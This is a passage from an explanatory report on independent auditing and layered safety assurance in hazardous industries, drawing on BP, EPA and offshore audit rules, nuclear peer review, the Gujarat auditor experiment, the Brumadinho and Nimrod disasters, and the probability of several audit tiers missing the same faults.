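Hopkins also argues more broadly that campaigns to win over employees' hearts and minds seldom change a company's culture, because the culture comes from how the company is organised, according to Future Media Training's *Organising for Safety* page for buyers of his 2019 book. In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo describe three situations at one oil and gas company in which they think decentralisation contributed to a bad outcome. They chose these cases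 to illustrate their argument, so the cases can't show how often decentralised companies manage such situations well.

There are good reasons to keep experts close to operations. An engineer who works at a refinery hears about problems before anyone writes them down and can inspect the equipment the same afternoon. If head office is responsible for safety, site managers may stop thinking of it as their job. The Baker Panel found that BP's corporate management had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and that this may have made process safety worse. The panel praised the creation of an engineering authority at each refinery.

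These reasons mostly concern where the expert works, while Hopkins is mainly concerned with whom the expert reports to. An engineer can work at the refinery but report to headquarters, an arrangement like that of the nuclear inspectors. Monteiro and colleagues want something similar, with more central control of risks but enough presence on site to deal with problems quickly. One drawback is that a site manager may be less open with a colleague who reports on him to headquarters.

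Balu's thesis at the Australian National University, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, examined Hopkins's argument. She gathered the views and experiences of 30 professionals at nine companies in Australia's resources sector and wrote a case study of each company. The safety specialists typically could not fulfil their responsibilities within their official roles, so they challenged the limits of those roles or worked around them.

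This supports Hopkins's view that organisation matters, but Balu found that a specialist's influence also depended on the support of company leaders, the management systems and her personal credibility. Companies widely expected their specialists to be persuasive, which suggests that they didn't expect to give them much authority.

Balu studied how much influence people thought they had and did not compare accident rates, so her findings can't show that a central reporting line prevents explosions. They do give a reason to worry about companies where the specialists seem to be coping, because a respected engineer who gets things done by working around the limits of her role takes that influence with her when she retires.

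### What BP changed after 2010

The Baker Panel pointed out that BP's refining business had no senior executive whose job was process safety. The Independent reported that BP agreed to adopt all of the panel's recommendations, including an independent monitor for five years. But the panel's brief covered only American refineries, and BP's next disaster, the Macondo blowout of April 2010, happened in its drilling business.

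That September, Bob Dudley, who was about to become chief executive, announced a central function called Safety and Operational Risk. Mark Bly, who had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout, headed it and reported directly to Dudley. It had its own specialists inside the operating units, audited those units against common standards, and had the authority to intervene in their technical work. BP also based its bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 on safety alone.

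This was close to what Hopkins recommends, but it is hard to tell how well it worked. BP has not had another accident on the scale of Macondo, which, for the reasons given earlier, is weak evidence that it did. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel examined.

### How the second tier fails

Reviewers often check whether a site complies with its rules instead of whether it is safe. The Baker Panel found that BP's audits mainly checked whether the refineries had the management systems required by law, and did not appear to test whether those systems worked. Auditors are drawn to checking compliance because it is quicker to assess than safety and harder to argue about.

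Gyenes describes a worse case, at an insecticide plant in Texas where toxic gas killed four workers in November 2014. The plant had gas detectors, but their alarms were set above the permitted concentration and did not get through to the workers. In 2007, an external auditor passed the detection system because it existed. The company then audited the plant itself six times before the accident, and none of those audits identified or effectively corrected the plant's serious, long-standing problems. The company's compliance audits between 2012 and 2014 took five times as long as the external one, so asking different questions would probably have helped the auditors more than extra time.

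Reviewers may also know too little about process safety. The Baker Panel had concerns about the qualifications of BP's auditors, and it found that BP had never properly defined how much its executives and refinery managers needed to know. *Leadership matters* (Hynds, Chambers and Prout, 2021) says that many senior leaders may lack the competence or confidence to discuss process safety when they visit a plant. Some companies now give them guides on what to look at, such as degraded equipment or the progress of repairs after an incident. The guides should improve these conversations, but executives still need to know enough to recognise a bad answer.

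Even competent reviewers eventually answer to the same chief executive as the people they review. BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits, Merritt said in a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007). A central reporting line helps get audits to executives, but it doesn't make them respond. Hopkins accepts this. The trade magazine Safety Solutions quotes him as saying of companies with no support for safety at the top, "It's hopeless, you won't get anywhere," and adding that people there may as well quit.

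The board can overrule the chief executive, but BP's directors relied on what management told them. The Baker Panel found that BP's process safety systems worked substantially worse than the company thought, and therefore wanted an independent monitor to report to the board every year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

British industry and regulators have agreed on a similar principle, that at least one board member should fully understand process safety and advise the others. At some of the companies Hynds and colleagues describe, that member is the operations director, who would be advising the board on the safety of the plants they run.

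## Independent audit in hazardous industries: appointment, evidence and payment

Outside auditors don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, so they should find it easier than employees do to tell the board that a plant is dangerous. But the company they audit usually chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again.

### How an audit runs

Suppose the owner of the fuel depot hires an auditing firm to examine the overfill trips on its tanks. They first agree on the criteria, which might be the depot's own procedures, the manufacturer's manuals, an engineering standard or the law. If they use only the depot's procedures, and those describe the wrong way to test a switch, a technician who tests it that way every year will pass the audit.

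They also agree on which tanks, which years and whose work the auditors will examine. Contractors maintain the switches at many depots, so a scope limited to the depot's own staff would leave out the people whose work matters most.

Khan and Verhulst advise companies to choose auditors for their competence rather than their availability. They add that a hired auditor has to limit his honesty, because he will lose the contract if he is too honest and look incompetent if he is not honest enough.

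Some regulators require auditing firms to be accredited, which means that another body has checked their people and methods. Accreditation makes it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor, but the company can still choose the most agreeable of the accredited firms.

At the depot, a good interviewer talks to technicians without their supervisor and asks them to show how they do a job, since most people can describe a procedure they don't follow. She then compares what they told her with the test records and the control-room log. Checklists help different auditors reach similar results, and Khan and Verhulst recommend them provided auditors also look beyond the list.

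The auditors then send the depot a draft so that its staff can correct errors of fact. This is fair, but it also gives the manager a chance to argue a "high" finding down to "medium", and someone who reads only the final version won't know the rating changed.

### What a sample of 60 records can show

A company with many depots may have thousands of test records, so the auditors read a sample. Suppose an auditor draws 60 records at random, and 5% of all the records show a fault, such as a late test. Each record has a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that all 60 are clean is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5%, so she will find at least one fault 95% of the time. In general:

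chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of records with a fault and n is the number she reads. (This assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole set.) If only 1% of the records are faulty, the same 60 will reveal a fault just 45% of the time, and she would have to read 299 to get back to 95%.

An auditor who finds no faults in 60 records can say with reasonable confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty. If the company has 2,000 records, almost 100 could still be faulty. If she finds one fault, the true share could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

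The calculation also assumes that she recognises a faulty record when she sees it. At Texas City, supervisors had signed off equipment checks that nobody had done, and a record like that looks perfect. If 5% of the records are faulty but she notices the problem in only one in five of them, her chance of finding anything drops to 45%, the same as if 1% were faulty.

She could read 180 records instead of 60, which would raise her chance to 84%. Or she could read the same 60 and compare each with the control-room log, which would show whether the valve closed that day. If this let her notice three out of every five faulty records, her chance would also be 84%. For a small team with two days on site, checking the log is probably the better use of time.

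An auditor who reads only the existing records will not find the tests that were never done. To find those, she has to start from the list of tanks and ask for each tank's test record. She also has to choose the sample herself, because a manager who picks 60 files for her, even to be helpful, will pick tidy ones.

Auditors often inspect the places where they expect problems, such as the oldest tanks or the busiest depot, instead of a random sample. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it gives no basis for estimating how common they are elsewhere.

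### The rules in different industries

American companies that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow two sets of rules, one from the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, and one from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Both require a company to check its own compliance at least every three years. At least one person on the audit team must know the process, but the whole team may be company employees, so a plant can meet the requirement for decades without using an outside auditor.

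Under a 2024 EPA decision, a plant has to hire a third-party auditor after a single reportable accident, which roughly means one that killed or injured someone, did serious damage on site or affected the neighbours. EPA or a state agency can also order an audit because of dangerous conditions at the plant.

The federal rule, *Third-party audits* (eCFR), is aimed at many of the weak points described above. The lead auditor must have experience with the type of plant being audited, may not gain financially from the result beyond the fee, and may not take a job with the company for two years after submitting the report. Plant staff may join the team, but an outsider must lead it. The report must summarise any significant changes between the draft and the final version. The company then has 90 days to respond to every finding, and a senior officer must certify the response under penalty of law.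 The board's audit committee gets a copy. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and it keeps the report at the plant without having to send it to EPA.

These requirements may not last. EPA first required third-party audits in 2017, dropped them in 2019 and brought them back in 2024, with compliance due by 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (February 2026) proposed either dropping them again or limiting them to plants with two accidents in five years. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, published by the law firm Spencer Fane in August 2026, reported that EPA was still reviewing the proposal and would likely issue a final rule late in the year. Either option would keep the audits EPA imposes when it settles cases against companies.

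The argument for waiting until the second accident is that most plants don't have one. Of 801 plants with a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 had no other in the following ten years. EPA also worries that there are too few good auditors, and that a bad one could distract a plant's staff from its real problems. In 2024 the agency had replied that neighbours shouldn't have to live through a second accident before anyone objective looks at the plant. It says it still agrees, but that it can't predict which plants will have another. But 279 of the 801, a little over a third, did have another, which seems a high enough rate to justify an audit after the first unless audits are useless or very expensive.

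EPA says it has found third-party audits helpful in legal settlements, but has no figures showing that they improve compliance when they replace a company's own audits. Under the narrower option, it would therefore collect data for ten years, after which the requirement would expire. EPA may learn less from this than it hopes, because a plant that has just had two accidents was probably unlucky as well as badly run, and will tend to have fewer afterwards whether or not anyone audits it. To see the effect of the audits, EPA would have to compare these plants with similar ones that had no third-party audits.

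EPA would also remove the two-year ban on working for the audited company because the ban might discourage experts who expect to work for the same large companies again, although that expectation is the reason for the ban.

Offshore oil has stricter rules. After the Macondo blowout, the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) required operators to have accredited firms audit their safety and environmental management systems (SEMS) from June 2015. *What are the auditing requirements for my SEMS program?*, a section of the federal code, bars the audit team's leader from any affiliation with the operator but lets the operator's own staff fill the other places. According to OSHAcademy, a training site, the first audit is due within two years and later ones at most three years apart, and BSEE gets the report within 60 days. In July 2025, BSEE (2025) was planning to update these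 audit requirements.

BSEE approves an accreditation body, which must meet an international standard for such bodies, and that body accredits the auditing firms. In 2015 the trade magazine *Offshore* reported, in *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*, that BSEE had approved one body, the Center for Offshore Safety, which had accredited four firms. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, had set up the Center. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill had warned in 2011 that the institute's lobbying made it unsuitable for policing the industry.

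Mines store their waste, a slurry of crushed rock and water called tailings, behind dams that grow as the mine does. Because the dams keep changing, a review visit every few years isn't enough. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, which a mining industry council, a United Nations agency and a group of investors published in 2020, calls for a standing board of independent engineers for the dams that could do the most harm. The board follows a dam's design, construction and operation for years, so it can notice slow changes that a newcomer would miss.

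Its members may grow attached to a design they have been advising on, so the standard adds a separate safety review by an outside engineering firm, at least every five years for the most dangerous dams and every ten for the rest. No firm may do two reviews in a row at the same dam. The standard is voluntary, and the mine pays both groups.

Nuclear operators inspect one another. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after Chernobyl. A team made up largely of engineers and managers from other plants spends a couple of weeks watching people work, then reports to the plant's owner in confidence. INPO has visited each American plant about every two years. WANO moved to a four-year interval after Fukushima in 2011.

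Peers know the work better than almost any hired auditor. They also have an unusual reason to be strict, which Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his book on INPO. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every nuclear plant, so each company had a stake in the others' safety. INPO presented its ratings to a room of chief executives, and the industry's insurer considered them when setting premiums. When the government shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had slept on duty, INPO criticised the owner's management so severely that the top executives soon left.

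A fuel depot has much less to lose when a competitor's tank explodes, so peer review might be gentler there. Keeping reviews secret helps plants to be open with their reviewers, but it also leaves the public unable to judge the reviews. Peers also tend to share assumptions. Before Fukushima, WANO's reviews dealt mostly with how well staff ran their plants, not with whether the plants could survive a disaster larger than their designers had planned for. Afterwards, WANO added severe accidents and emergency planning to its reviews.

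| Scheme | Who examines the plant | Interval or trigger | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety audits | Anyone competent, including company staff | Every 3 years | The company |
| US offshore safety systems (2013 rule) | Team led by an accredited outside firm | Within 2 years, then every 3 | The company and the regulator |
| US chemical accident rule (2024 version) | Team led by an independent auditor | After one reportable accident, or on an agency's order | The company and its board's audit committee |
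| Tailings dams: standing board | Independent engineers | Continuing | The mine's operator |
| Tailings dams: safety review | A different outside firm each time | Every 5 or 10 years | The mine's operator |
| Nuclear peer review | Staff of other operators | About every 2 years (INPO) or 4 (WANO) | The plant's owner, in confidence |

### An experiment with auditors' pay

Most evidence about hired auditors comes from scandals, which can't show how often auditors slant their reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that measured this.

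In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year to measure the pollution from their chimneys and drains. As safeguards, the state certified the auditors, limited how many plants each team could audit, and didn't let an auditor stay with the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors.

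The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new audit system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, so the plant could not withhold payment. Engineers from local colleges repeated the measurements at some plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants kept the existing system.

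Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors missed or hid at least 88% of the violations. Bad instruments alone can't explain this pattern, because random errors would not cluster just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical plant from the median to around the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of the state regulator closing them or cutting off their electricity. In a companion experiment, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, with little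 effect on average pollution. More visits don't seem to help much if inspectors know too little about which plants to visit.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the researchers could rule out that the new system simply had better auditors.

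The result should be applied to process safety with care. All the plants in the trial had outside auditors, so it doesn't answer EPA's question of whether outsiders do better than a company's own staff. The trial also relied on measurements that a second engineer could repeat a few days later. Someone could recheck an overfill trip that way, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a depot has enough supervisors. Central payment would still remove the auditor's fear of losing the client. Gujarat itself adopted random assignment in 2015, and in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

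### Who finds more violations

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. The auditors checked working conditions, including safety, against a code of conduct. They reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

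These are statistical associations, and nobody repeated the audits to find the true number of violations. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't observe. A returning auditor might also report fewer violations because the previous audit got the factory to fix some of them. Still, the result on payment agrees with that of the Gujarat experiment. The result on repeat visits supports the tailings standard's ban on consecutive reviews, although a new auditor has to spend the first day learning what the last one already knew.

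If the depot's owner took these findings seriously, it would pay for better training, send mixed teams and change the auditors regularly. It could do this without changing who pays for the audits.

### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The waste buried the mine's offices and canteen at lunchtime, killing 270 people. Four months earlier, engineers from the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had certified the dam as stable.

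Vale's lawyers commissioned a panel of four geotechnical engineers to find the physical cause. Robertson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure of Feijão Dam I* that the cause was static liquefaction, in which loose, wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. The dam was steep, the tailings inside it held too much water, and its builders had raised it in stages on top of older tailings. The instruments showed no clear sign of trouble beforehand, so the people living and working below depended on engineers' calculations.

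Engineers express these calculations as a factor of safety, the strength of the dam divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of collapse, and a common minimum for liquefaction is 1.3. TÜV SÜD calculated about 1.09 and certified the dam anyway. Another consultancy, Potamos, had calculated about 1.06, and according to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale then gave the work to TÜV SÜD.

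Emails that Brazilian investigators obtained show that the engineers understood the problem. In May 2018 one of them, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam's safety factor would probably fall short of 1.3. In that case, he wrote, they strictly could not sign a stability declaration, and the mine would have to stop work at once. He expected Vale to pressure them, as always, and ask whether they would sign if the dam didn't pass. They signed one declaration in June and another in September.

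In 2020, prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide and alleged that TÜV SÜD had wanted to protect its other business with Vale. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of manipulating audits to obtain false stability certificates, and Vale settled the case in 2023 for about $56 million.

The auditor's fee does not fully explain the disaster. A committee set up by Vale's board and led by a former Supreme Court judge reported in 2020 that people at the company had known since 2003 that the dam was fragile. An honest auditor would have told Vale little that was new. But the certificate also went to the government, and under Brazilian rules a refusal to certify the dam would have stopped the mine. This made refusal very expensive for Vale, and therefore for TÜV SÜD. The more serious the consequences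 of failing an audit, the more a company gains from a lenient auditor. A regulator that attaches heavy consequences to an audit therefore has more reason to choose and pay the auditor itself.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had leaked and most likely caught fire on a very hot air duct in the same compartment.

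The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. It should have exposed this danger, since the fuel pipes and the hot duct had been close together for decades. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed over the safety case in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to the ministry.

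The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had once been part of it, as an independent adviser to check the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed employee to the meeting where the ministry accepted the work, and asked no useful questions there. It later signed off the safety case without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

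QinetiQ could have found the unfinished work by checking a few hazards. If it had picked five at random, the chance that BAE Systems had finished dealing with all five was 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%.

BAE Systems didn't choose or pay QinetiQ, so the Gujarat reforms would have changed little here. But QinetiQ's client, the ministry's Nimrod team, was also waiting for the safety case and wanted to declare the job finished. Criticism from QinetiQ would have disappointed its client, much as at Brumadinho, although Haddon-Cave's account suggests inattention more than pressure. Repeating some of the adviser's work, as the college engineers did in Gujarat, would probably have caught that inattention.

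Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the aircraft instead of by paid consultants. He also proposed an airworthiness regulator independent of the teams that buy and maintain aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

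## How the tiers work together: coverage, follow-up and shared failures

An extra checker who doesn't examine the work adds nothing, as with the adviser who signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it. A company with several tiers of assurance therefore needs to know who has checked what, whether anyone fixed the faults they found, and whether all the checkers are likely to miss the same faults.

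### Drawing an assurance map

An assurance map is a table that lists a company's hazards or controls down the side and its sources of evidence across the top. Each cell records what that source has examined. Khan and Verhulst borrow the idea from enterprise risk management, which covers all of a company's risks, including financial ones. A small map for one of the fuel depot's petrol tanks might look like this:

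| What could go wrong | Depot staff | Company specialists | Internal audit | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks | Measure the level by hand every week | Read the fault log last year | Nothing | Read the calibration certificates |
| Overfill trip fails | Test it every year | Read the test records | Read the test records | Read the test records |
| Trip left switched off | Note it in the shift log | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
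| Tank floor corrodes | Look for leaks | Inspected the inside six years ago | Nothing | Read the inspection report |
| Bund wall cracks | Look at it every month | Nothing | Nothing | Walked round it last year |

Three groups have read the same test records for the trip, but nobody outside the depot has checked whether staff switch it back on after a test. Even an occasional failure to do so makes an overflow much more likely. Internal audit could drop its review of the test records and spend the day comparing the shift log with the control system's record of when the trip was off.

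Some empty cells are acceptable. The bund can't prevent an explosion, so a monthly check by the depot's staff and an occasional visit by an outsider may be enough. Filling every cell would take up a lot of staff time and leave the specialists less time for the tank floor.

A map that contains only ticks can be worse than no map. The row for the trip would have four ticks, although three of them depend on what a technician wrote on the test sheet. Recording what each reviewer examined makes the duplication obvious.

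Khan and Verhulst suggest drawing the map's rows from the company's list of major accident hazards, its incident records, earlier audits, problems that executives keep noticing on site visits, and blind spots described in industry journals. The journals matter because a company's own records can't contain a hazard that nobody there has recognised. A map of Buncefield, for example, would probably have had a row for the high-level switch, but nobody would have thought to add one for its padlock.

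### When each tier visits

Khan and Verhulst leave 6 to 12 months between tiers, for good reason. If the specialists arrive a month after the depot's own audit, they will mostly record the same unrepaired faults. If they wait three years, new faults will have replaced the old ones and it will be hard to tell whether the first repairs lasted.

If the depot audits its trips in March 2027, the specialists come between September 2027 and March 2028, and the outside auditors between March 2028 and March 2029. A bad habit that starts the week after the depot's own audit could therefore continue for almost two years before the outside auditors see it.

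The delay also gives the site two chances to fix faults before the outsiders come. If the depot has just repaired a valve for the second time, the outsiders will find it working and may underestimate how often it sticks. They should ask when each recent fault began and how long it lasted, as well as what is broken today.

Reviews should sometimes come early, and companies already bring audits forward after a serious incident or a poor result. Khan and Verhulst list signs that a company's internal checks are too weak, including repeated incidents, fines, slow progress on high-risk repairs, fading corporate memory and unclear accountability. Most of these would also be reasons to audit sooner, though Khan and Verhulst don't present them that way.

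It would also make sense to bring a review forward when the facts the last one relied on have changed. If the depot installs a new type of switch, hires a different maintenance contractor or starts receiving petrol faster, the previous auditor's conclusions may no longer apply.

Managers can also set numerical triggers for a review, such as three gauge faults in a month. The gauge at Buncefield stuck about four times a month, so this rule would have prompted a review well before the explosion if someone had been counting the faults. Managers should choose the number in advance, because after the third fault they may be tempted to call it bad luck.

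Companies usually face more pressure to delay an audit than to bring it forward. H2tools, a website on hydrogen safety, describes a company whose regular process safety audit came due while another firm was negotiating to buy it. Some people recommended postponing the audit, but the company went ahead because of the regulatory implications of a delay. The auditors thought its safety system was in fairly good shape. They still made 35 findings, which was not unusual for the company, and three corrective actions from the previous audit were unfinished. A company without a legal deadline could let its reviewers bring an audit forward without approval but require the board to approve any postponement.

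### From finding to repair

The Federal Safety Commissioner's *Corrective Action Reports (CARs) and the auditing process* (2023), a fact sheet for an Australian government accreditation scheme, gives two grounds for a finding. Either the company's written safety system doesn't meet the scheme's criteria, or the company doesn't follow its system. The missing padlock at Buncefield might not have led to a finding on either ground, since technicians could have followed a written test exactly and still left the switch disabled. To catch this, the criteria would have to require that the switch work after the test.

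Suppose a specialist from head office finds that a worn part prevents the overfill trip on one tank from closing the valve. She tells the depot manager, who stops filling the tank or assigns someone to watch the level. She then writes up the finding with her evidence and a risk rating.

The finding needs an owner who can get the work done, which here probably means the depot manager rather than a technician who can't order parts. Khan and Verhulst recommend a workshop in which the people who will do the repair choose the remedy and the deadline. In their experience, this works better than generic instructions from headquarters, which may not suit every site. But the site might choose the cheapest remedy, so the specialist should at least be able to object.

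The company records all this in a database. Khan and Verhulst want the database to send automatic reminders, and they want a department independent of the sites to run it. Owners of high-risk actions have to report progress every month or quarter.

Then the part turns out to be out of stock, and the manager asks for another six months. Under Khan and Verhulst's rule, each extension needs approval from one level higher in the company than the last. The regional manager might approve the first, the operations director the second and the chief executive the third. Asking becomes more embarrassing each time, and problems that remain unfixed eventually reach the people with the largest budgets.

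The request should also give the risk of waiting. The gauge sticks 0.5 times a year and the operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, so if the depot uses the tank normally without a working trip, it overflows 0.05 times a year, a 1 in 40 chance over six months. With a working trip, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. An executive who sees those figures may prefer to pay for a faster delivery or take the tank out of service.

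Strict rules on extensions also have a disadvantage, because a manager who doesn't want to call the operations director may decide that the repair is finished when it isn't. The database should therefore prevent anyone from closing an action without evidence. Khan and Verhulst list training attendance, procedures, photographs and laboratory results as examples of evidence. Some of these are weak. An attendance sheet shows only that technicians were in the room, and a photograph of a new part doesn't show that the valve closes. For this finding, the evidence should be a full test, from rising liquid to closed valve.

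Someone else should then check a sample of the closed actions. Under Khan and Verhulst's approach, internal audit or another assigned group checks a random sample, and high-risk actions go back to the leader of the original audit. If managers have wrongly closed one action in ten, a random check of 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the wrongly closed actions.

The company's other depots may have the same worn part. Khan and Verhulst have often seen sites of the same organisation keep their audit results confidential from each other, so each site has to discover the fault for itself.

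Many companies are bad at following up audit findings. Allford (2014), in *The Process Safety Audit*, called timely follow-up and closure the most problematic part of safety auditing. Outside industry, *Problems in dealing with problems* used text-analysis software and close reading to study 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020. It found that organisations had failed to notice problems, understand what they meant or act on them, which let the problems grow. Governments tend to hold inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the study can't show how often organisations fail in these ways without a disaster.

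### What companies actually correct

Closing an audit finding doesn't necessarily make a site safer. *Audit masquerade*, by Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, examined 327 corrective actions from audits and found that the link between the audits and physical improvements in safety was weak. Hutchinson discussed the results on the podcast *The Safety of Work*, and the episode notes contrast administrative intentions with practical safety.

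The padlock at Buncefield illustrates the choice. A company that discovered the problem could have rewritten the test procedure, held a training session, fitted the padlocks or bought a switch that technicians couldn't accidentally leave disabled. Rewriting the procedure would have been the cheapest and quickest option and the easiest to prove to an auditor, but it would have worked only as long as every technician remembered it.

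Correcting paperwork is sometimes the right fix, as when technicians test a switch the wrong way because the manual is wrong. A count of physical and administrative actions is also a poor measure of how much risk each one removed. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits improve the safety of work.

The same researchers looked at audits from the other direction in *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024). They read 44 major accident reports and picked out the passages in which investigators said what could have happened differently. This gave them nine kinds of audit failure in four groups:

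- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- Audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or missed the threat entirely while praising the site's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the last kind of failure "failing silently". It resembles the overfill trip fault that technicians can find only by testing. An auditor who misses a dangerous fault writes the same reassuring report as one who has examined a safe site, and managers who read it may stop worrying. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a broader version of this problem, in which safety work gives people confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

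The accident reports are biased because every site in the sample had an accident, and the investigators already knew which warning mattered when they wrote that an auditor should have seen it. The study shows what investigators expect of audits, but it can't show how often audits prevent accidents, because prevented accidents don't lead to accident reports.

*Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) goes further and argues that auditing of safety management systems has become a ritual that distracts organisations from making work safer. Its reasons include paperwork that companies produce only for the audit, a lack of worker participation, and the pursuit of good scores for their own sake. It recommends treating audits with caution, which seems fair, but an organisation that gave them up altogether would still need another way to discover failures such as the unfitted padlocks.

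### When all the tiers miss the same thing

If three tiers each miss 10% of defects and their misses are independent, all three miss 1 defect in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each tier's misses come from one shared cause, such as a test sheet that all three rely on and that is wrong. This is a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause defeats several controls or several tiers at once. Each tier's 10% then divides into 1% from the shared cause and 9% from causes of its own. All three miss the defect whenever the shared cause operates, and also when their separate causes happen to coincide:

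0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0107

That is about 1 time in 93, almost eleven times as often as if they were independent. Engineers use the same method, the beta-factor model, for duplicate pumps and valves. In general:

chance that all tiers miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that one tier misses a defect, β is the share of its misses that come from the shared cause, and n is the number of tiers. (The formula double-counts the tiny chance that both things happen together.)

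| Number of tiers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

Adding tiers can never bring the miss rate below 1 in 100, because the shared cause alone produces that many misses. Halving the shared part to a twentieth would improve the rate for three tiers from 1 in 93 to about 1 in 171.

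The usual shared causes are ordinary. Reviewers often read the same documents, as with the test records in the depot's assurance map. They may share an assumption, for example that a tank that has never overflowed has a reliable gauge. They may all depend on the same company for their income, so that an unwelcome finding is risky for each of them. (AI developers meet another version of the problem when they use one AI model to check another.)

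If one corporate expert trains every site's auditors, as Khan and Verhulst recommend, their results are easier to compare. But if she doesn't know what the padlock is for, the auditors won't learn it from her. A company can keep the common training and also have someone trained elsewhere audit a few sites.

A reviewer can also adopt a mistake by reading the previous report before doing their own checks. If the specialists have written that the trip is sound, the outside auditors will probably look harder at something else. That saves time if the specialists are right, but makes any mistake of theirs more likely to go unnoticed. To reduce this risk, the outside auditors could examine a few tanks before reading the specialists' conclusions.

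Even reviewers with nothing in common may miss the same defects, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 90% of defects are easy to find and each tier misses only 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each tier misses 91% of them. Each tier then misses 10% of all defects on average, but about 7.5%, or 1 in 13, get past all three.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found something similar in a 1986 software experiment. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. Although they worked separately, their versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

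A company can't easily measure how often its tiers miss the same faults. It could plant harmless faults, such as a test record with an impossible date, and see which ones each tier reports. If three independent tiers each missed 10% of 300 planted faults, all three would be expected to miss 0.3 of the same faults on average. If a tenth of each tier's misses were common to all three, they would jointly miss about three. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, though, so good results would offer only limited reassurance.

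### How extra checkers can make things worse

In the discussion so far, an additional tier has at worst wasted money. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in 2004 that it can also be dangerous. His article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, concerns the rush to put more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001. It gives three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

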